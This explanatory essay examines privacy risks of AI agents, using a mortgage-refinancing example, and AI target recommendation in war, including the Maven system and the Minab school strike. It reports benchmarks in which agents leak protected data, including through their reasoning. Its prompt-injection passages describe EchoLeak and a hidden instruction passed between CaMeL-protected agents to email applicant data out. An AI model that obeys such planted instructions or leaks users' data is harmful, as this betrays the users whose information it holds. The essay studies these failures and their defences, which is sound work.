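In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed understanding privacy as "contextual integrity" rather than as secrecy or control. On this view, the setting in which someone shares information creates expectations about where it may go, and a flow that breaks those expectations violates privacy even if the information is not secret. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five features that define a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it moves (the "transmission principle"). For example, a patient's medication history can properly go from her to a doctor in confidence, but it should not go to a travel website.

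For the refinancing, the subject is the borrower, the sender is her agent, the recipient is Lender A, and the condition is that the lender will use the information to assess her application. These four stay fixed while the type of information varies.

| Information | May the agent send it to Lender A? |
|---|---|
| Income and mortgage balance | Yes. The lender needs both to judge whether she can afford the loan. |
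| Complete payslips | Only if the lender requires the documents as proof. A payslip may also show a trade union subscription. |
| Her maximum rate of 4.6% | No. The lender could raise its 4.4% offer, at a cost to her of about £1,200 over three years. |
| Payments that suggest she has a child | No, but if the lender asks about dependants or childcare costs, she has to answer truthfully. |
| A new job in another town | Not as a guess from her transactions. If the form asks about expected changes, she has to confirm the facts and disclose them. |

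A list of secret topics would not work, because whether to disclose the job depends on who would receive the information. The adviser needs to know about it, the lender may be entitled to ask, and a surveyor valuing the house has no reason to know. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that an agent also has to judge how much information its purpose requires. If Lender A only wants to know whether the borrower earns enough for a provisional quote, a salary range is sufficient.

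Contextual integrity helps less where expectations are unsettled. Lenders may come to expect every applicant's agent to share a year of transactions, but a common practice is not necessarily fair. Nissenbaum asks whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of its setting, here responsible lending, better than the old one. Reasonable people will disagree, so firms and regulators have to decide some of these questions before an agent can follow the answers.

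### Do agents share only what a task requires?

Fu and colleagues tested nine models on simulated office tasks based on 125 scenarios. Each scenario normally included four items the recipient needed and four they should not receive. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed something sensitive in 28% of cases. Agents that passed on more of the needed information tended to leak more, although the correlation was moderate (0.40).

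Newer models still leak sensitive information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in applications such as email, calendars and Slack. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a confidential background check in its message to the hiring manager. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 94.4%. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, so being able to do the work did not ensure that an agent kept protected information confidential.

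These rates greatly overstate the risk in routine work, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so the comparisons between rates are more useful. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different agent software, so a bank has to test the whole product, not only the model. On average, the agents leaked 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences. They were better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any context than information that is sensitive only in some, such as the borrower's maximum rate.

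Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of individual runs, and over five runs it leaked at least once on 46% of tasks. If each run had carried an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, the five-run figure would have been 86%. It was lower because the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks, so a deployer can find many of them by testing its own common tasks a few times before launch.

An agent can also disclose information in its written reasoning, without sending a message to anyone. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning of models acting as personal assistants. In their main test, a model received a fictional user's profile with 26 fields, such as age and health conditions, and had to decide whether to share a given field in a situation such as booking a restaurant. The instructions told it to replace personal data in its reasoning with placeholders. Seven of the eight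 reasoning models followed this instruction about 1% of the time or less, and DeepSeek-R1 about 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts contained the user's personal data.

In the study, lengthening the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 word fragments made answers that protected private data about 10 percentage points more common, but it also made reasoning that contained private data about 12 points more common. Some of that data reached the answer, because part of the reasoning appeared there in 5.5% of outputs. A simple attack could often extract more. The study covered only open models, since many commercial providers hide the full reasoning.

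*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same pattern in four newer model families. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B, a small model, leaked protected information in 42% of its answers, down from 55% with reasoning off. But 65% of its replies exposed protected information when the reasoning was counted too. Telling models not to repeat personal data made no significant difference. A bank that checks only what its agent sends to customers would miss protected information in the reasoning, which engineers, contractors or an intruder might read in the logs.

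### Instructions hidden in other people's text

The leaks described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also cause an agent to leak information through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one sequence of text, with no reliable marker of which parts carry authority.

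*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the model to find private data and send it out. If a system lacks any one of the three, an attacker could not easily steal data through prompt injection, but could still distort the system's recommendations.

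EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined all three. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider's email could lead Copilot to send out data from a user's organisation without the user clicking on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical. *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025) says that it scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that Microsoft fixed it before the details became public in June 2025, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

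The EchoLeak attacker needed no permission to open the files, because Copilot already had it. An access review would have shown an authorised assistant reading an authorised user's documents. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) described a later flaw of the same kind, SearchLeak, that could expose emails and files if a user clicked a malicious link.

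The refinancing agent needs all three capabilities because it holds payslips, reads lenders' websites and sends applications. Its mandate helps by restricting disclosure to three lenders, but the gateway has to enforce that restriction on every route by which data can leave, not only email.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The refinancing agent does not need the borrower's medical letters, so it should not be able to open them. But *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) points out that strict separation may be infeasible because information is entangled. For example, the borrower's income and union subscription are on the same payslip. Software could extract the income and discard the rest, but a lender that wants proof may accept only the original.

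Another approach, called information-flow control, attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. If the payslips have the label "permitted lenders only", a summary of them gets the same label, and the gateway stops the agent from emailing that summary to an estate agent. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, stores the labels with the files themselves, so they still apply after a restart and in later sessions.

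Labels spread quickly because a language model mixes everything it reads. After an hour, each sentence the agent writes may carry the labels of every document it has opened, and the gateway will block nearly everything the agent writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". *Sightline* (2026) tries to keep only the labels of inputs that contributed to an output. In its tests, the method removed significantly more of the unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives, and no attack got past a policy based on the remaining labels. *Flowsh* warns that blocking without a way to ask for approval can stop harmless work. Labels do little against the mosaic effect, because a sensitive conclusion drawn entirely from unrestricted records will have no restriction.

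CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. For the borrower, the program might fetch offers from two lenders, have the second model extract the rate and fees from each page, and show her the cheaper offer. A hidden instruction on a lender's page could still make the second model report a false rate, but it could not add a step that sends her payslips to a stranger.

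Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss in completed tasks may be larger in practice. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival design, reported that both designs resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, but CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as the rival when both enforced data rules.

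Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the applicant database passed from one agent to the next as part of a request, and the last agent obeyed it and emailed the data to an outsider. In the paper's wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it on each agent. A version that kept instructions and data apart between agents reduced the rate to 0.0% but completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

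An agent using CaMeL can overshare even when nobody is attacking it, because the planning model may decide to send too much. A separate check on each disclosure can help. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes earlier work on form-filling assistants in which a supervising model checks each field against the recipient and the purpose, passes on only the approved fields, and asks the user when in doubt. This approach suits a loan application better than a conversation, because a loan application consists mostly of fields.

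Deleting data early limits what a later mistake or attack can expose. The bank can keep the records it would need to answer a complaint in an archive that the agent cannot read, and delete the agent's working copies and guesses about the borrower much sooner. The agent's written reasoning is a good candidate for early deletion, since it often contains private data and is unreliable as evidence. If a dispute is already under way, the bank has to keep the data it still holds.

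### Data-protection duties

Two GDPR principles, which also apply in the UK, bear directly on these choices. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. A bank that holds transaction data to run a current account cannot assume that its mortgage adviser may search it for signs of a baby.

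General-purpose agents make both principles harder to apply because nobody knows in advance what they will be asked to do. The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly, and that agents may process more data than a task needs or unintentionally infer special category data. Its examples of poor design include agents connected to databases they don't need for their tasks. The report also describes opportunities, such as agents that help people manage their privacy. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance.

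A developer can work out which records to connect and when to delete them if the purpose is "comparing three-year fixed mortgages for this customer". A purpose like "helping customers with their finances" is probably too vague to limit anything. The bank can define a new purpose when the customer asks for something else.

It may still be unclear who has to comply. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Digital Watch reports that the controller becomes harder to identify when agents from several companies exchange and combine data without human involvement. If the borrower's agent hires a document collector from another firm, the contract should specify what that firm may keep, but it cannot remove either party's legal duties.

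### Are conversations with an AI confidential?

People tell AI systems things they would otherwise tell a lawyer, and a court may later order someone to hand over the conversation. Rakoff (2026) considered this issue in *United States v. Heppner*, which he believed was the first US case to raise it. Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defences. He included information from his lawyers and later shared the documents with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents seized the documents when they arrested him in November 2025.

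US law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In February 2026, Judge Rakoff ruled that documents Heppner had produced using Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to collect the conversations, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, and sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. A separate protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply because his lawyers had not directed him to write the documents. Any privileged information he typed into Claude also lost its protection.

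The judge left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer had told the client to use the system, in which case the system might resemble an expert working for the lawyer. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the ruling also did not settle what happens with non-public tools or different privacy policies. The foundation contrasts the ruling with a Michigan civil case in which a party without a lawyer used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also reaches some business services, so paying for a corporate account may not be enough to preserve privilege.

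Critics worry about people who cannot afford much of a lawyer's time. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the Heppner ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege. This concern is reasonable because a client may need software just to understand her lawyer's letter. But Heppner's use went well beyond translation, and the court had to apply existing privilege law. Until higher courts or legislators change that law, someone in a dispute should ask a lawyer before describing the case to a public chatbot.

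### Does withholding information make advice worse?

Privacy rules can deprive an adviser of the facts it needs. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalised assistance and a privacy risk. In Green and colleagues' experiments, replacing private data in the reasoning with placeholders made the models, on average, about 3 percentage points less likely to share inappropriate fields, but also about 8 points less likely to share fields the task required. The agents in *CI-Work* showed a similar trade-off. These studies measured whether agents passed on the right information, so they give only indirect evidence about the quality of advice.

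In the mortgage example, with a 70% chance that the borrower would stay for three years, switching had an expected gain of only £100. If the adviser knew which customers in her position would stay, and advised only those customers to switch, the average gain would be £700 (0.7 × £1,000). Knowing this single fact about each customer is therefore worth up to £600 per customer.

This argument strongly supports letting the adviser know about the move but only weakly supports letting it search years of transactions, because it can ask the borrower whether she expects to sell within three years. She knows more about her plans than her payments reveal, she can see why the question matters, and she can decline to answer and accept less precise advice. The GDPR requires personal data to be adequate for its purpose, which supports asking, and limited to what is necessary, which counts against the search.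 The bank can then use her answer to advise her without passing it to Lender A, unless the application requires it. Some customers will forget a relevant fact or misunderstand the question, and a search might produce better advice for them. The bank could offer the search as a separate option, show customers which records the adviser would read, and let them correct any conclusion before the adviser relies on it.

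## What happens when the recommendation is to use force?

People whom an army has mistaken for a military target cannot correct the error before the army acts, as a borrower can with a bank. Armed forces, much like banks, use advisory systems because they hold more information than their staff can read. But most rules for military AI concern weapons that attack by themselves, and a system that only recommends targets can fall outside those rules.

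### From sensor data to a list of targets

The best-known military decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme that used software to pick out objects in drone video.

A system of this kind typically first puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and existing intelligence files on one map. Detection software marks objects that look like launchers, vehicles or headquarters. The system then matches these objects with the intelligence files, so a building in this morning's image may carry a label an analyst gave it years ago. It nominates targets that fit the commander's priorities, ranks them by importance or by how soon they may move, and may suggest which aircraft or missile could hit each one. Officers accept, change or reject these suggestions. Other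 staff estimate the harm to civilians and give legal advice before a commander authorises the strike.

An officer can check the building's label, which is a retrieved record, against a recent photograph, but no document can confirm the ranking, which is advice. Both appear on the same screen, and people now do less of the work that used to separate them. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven could match, with about 20 people, the targeting work that took more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

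A missile fired on Maven's recommendation flies to a place that an officer has approved, but an autonomous weapon selects its own target. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter it detects, without anyone approving the target.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means something like a particular formation of tanks, not all tanks of a given model. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find potential targets, alert the operator to them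 and decide when to fire.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before forces use them.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior approval necessary? |
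|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends targets and is not part of a weapon system | No | No |
| Weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that hunts for enemy vehicles | Yes | Yes, unless the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver for urgent military need |

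The first row is the gap, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people, and the size of the gap depends on how broadly one reads that definition. One could argue that Maven is related equipment for every missile it helps to direct, which would put it in the second row, subject to duties on testing and human judgement but not to senior approval. On a narrower reading, none of the directive applies to it.

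*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close the gap by treating the software that leads from sensor data to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. The testing duties would then cover the stage where many targeting errors begin. The proposal needs a limit, since maps and weather forecasts also inform strikes. It could reasonably cover only software that nominates or ranks particular targets.

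On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the account above follows the January 2023 version.

Officials sometimes describe the 2023 directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already made the same point about the earlier version. The official may have been describing what US forces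 do, but the directive allows an approved autonomous weapon to attack without a further human decision.

Some members of Congress want rules that also cover AI recommendations. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defense secretary in a letter how the revised directive would guard against friendly fire, including fire that follows an AI system's targeting advice. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision meant to keep authority over lethal force with people. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That rule would apply to Maven whether or not Maven is a weapon system, because it covers planning. But the bill does not specify what the judgment should involve,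 so a quick glance at a list might satisfy the requirement.

### The duties that still apply

The law of war governs an attack however the attacker found the target. Its main rules on targeting are in a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles as binding:

- **Distinction.** Forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian buildings.
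- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.
- **Weapons review.** A state must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law.

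The treaty mentions schools by name. If there is doubt about whether a school is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume it is not. The Pentagon added a similar presumption of civilian status to its law-of-war manual in 2023.

These duties fall on people, so an officer who accepts Maven's nomination must still ask whether further checking is feasible. The legal test is based on the information reasonably available to the officer at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. Whether a mistake was reasonable depends on facts such as the age of the photograph and whether the officer could easily have found a newer one.

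Weapons review is less suited to software that recommends targets. Lawyers disagree about whether such software is a "means or method of warfare". Even if it is, a review before purchase examines the program, but the intelligence files the program draws on change every day.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that the strike killed at least 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

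*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The title goes further than the findings, since the officials named AI as one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. NOTUS reports that old data had apparently left the school labelled as a military facility, and Newsweek reports that officials ignored warnings.

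Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because software can work as designed and still pass on a false record. Palantir's responsibility depends on whether Maven showed officers how old the record was, and whether it ranked a target with stale evidence as confidently as one with fresh evidence. Neither has been made public.

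Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final call. Both are probably right, but we can't tell from either statement what that person checked.

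Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". As reported, the terms would not have prevented Claude from helping to recommend targets to an officer, so they had much the same gap as the directive.

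It is also hard to know how much difference AI made. In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and its databases still showed the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target had tried to raise the alarm before the strike. Outdated records and an unheeded warning led to this disaster without any AI. If a system like Maven draws on the same neglected records to nominate hundreds of targets in a day, more of the errors in those records will reach a commander, and the staff who might have caught them will have less time to check each target.

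The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that a related intelligence review had been delayed (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

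### One target every 86 seconds

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This figure measures only how fast the process produced strikes, though critics can easily mistake it for the time someone spent on each target.

Suppose 50 teams worked for 24 hours. They would have 1,200 team-hours for 1,000 targets, or 72 minutes each. If other staff had fully prepared half of the targets before the war, the teams would have 144 minutes for each of the rest. If instead the teams had to prepare every target and rejected two nominations for each one they accepted, they would have only 24 minutes per nomination. These scenarios are invented, but all of them are consistent with an average of one target every 86 seconds.

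Targets prepared early can also become outdated. Analysts may have spent days studying a building that was added to the target list years ago, but that work is useless if the building has since become a school. For Minab, the time since anyone last verified the site may matter more than the time an officer spent approving it.

An investigator would need records of individual targets to find out how much review took place:

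- The date of the newest image and of the last human check on what the site was.
- Who opened the file, what they looked at, and for how long.
- What the system recommended, and what people changed.
- Every objection, with the name of the person who dismissed it and the reason.
- The nominations that officers rejected, since a list on which they rejected nothing deserves suspicion.

Much of this probably exists, because software that displays targets can log who opened them. An outside body could examine a sample in secret and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of targets whose latest check was more than a year old.

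### Does AI targeting spare civilians?

Militaries argue that better information leads to fewer mistakes. In a 2018 paper for UN talks in Geneva, the United States wrote that AI could help commanders notice civilians and civilian buildings, and cited Project Maven as an example. This is a strong argument, because a tired or rushed analyst may miss a playground that software would mark in every image, and a better-informed commander can choose a smaller weapon or wait until a street is empty.

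However, the number of mistakes depends on how many strikes an army makes as well as how precise they are. If an army makes 100 strikes and 2% hit the wrong place, it makes two such mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, it makes ten. A supporter could answer that more strikes may end a war sooner, so the fair comparison is civilian harm for the same military result. That is the right comparison, but no government has published the data needed to make it.

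The International Committee of the Red Cross's position falls between those of the militaries and their strongest critics. Since 2021 it has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. It has not asked for a ban on decision-support systems, and accepts that they could help forces protect civilians by collecting and analysing information faster. But it insists that people must make the legal judgements about an attack, with enough time and information to do so. It also warns about automation bias.

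Critics say that speed can make human approval meaningless. Their most specific evidence is a 2024 report on Gaza by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which quoted anonymous intelligence officers on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, although the army reportedly knew that around 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. At that error rate, 1,000 approvals would include about 100 misidentified people, and checking that each target was male would catch few of them. The Israeli military denied that a system chose its targets. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

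The 20-second figure comes from an officer's recollection of the work, so it is better evidence about review than an average of strikes per day, though other units may have worked differently. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. Ruben Gallego also fears a political effect, telling NOTUS that taking humans out of these decisions makes it "easier for you to go to war".

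The Pentagon says responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. This is legally sound, but in practice a junior officer could take the blame for decisions that others made about staffing, data and pace. If the reports about Minab are accurate, the people who cut civilian-protection staff and left old records in the files had at least as much influence on the outcome as whoever approved the target.

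### What Geneva and Shenzhen left open

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop rules within two years, but did not settle whether they will be binding. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) adds that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.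 One diplomat who supported new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Even a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons might not cover a system like Maven. Countries still have not agreed on a definition of these weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the working text from the talks describes them as systems that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. By all accounts so far, a person intervened at Minab. A US-led declaration on military AI from 2023 covers decision-support systems, and dozens of countries have endorsed it, but it is voluntary.

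After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

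As Bessent described it, the understanding is wider than the Geneva talks because it covers decisions as well as weapons. It is also wider than a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer examines the evidence for each target, or that a commander approves a list of 200 targets with one signature. It could even mean that someone watches a screen and may press stop. Neither government has said which of these it accepts, or how the other could verify that the standard was being met.
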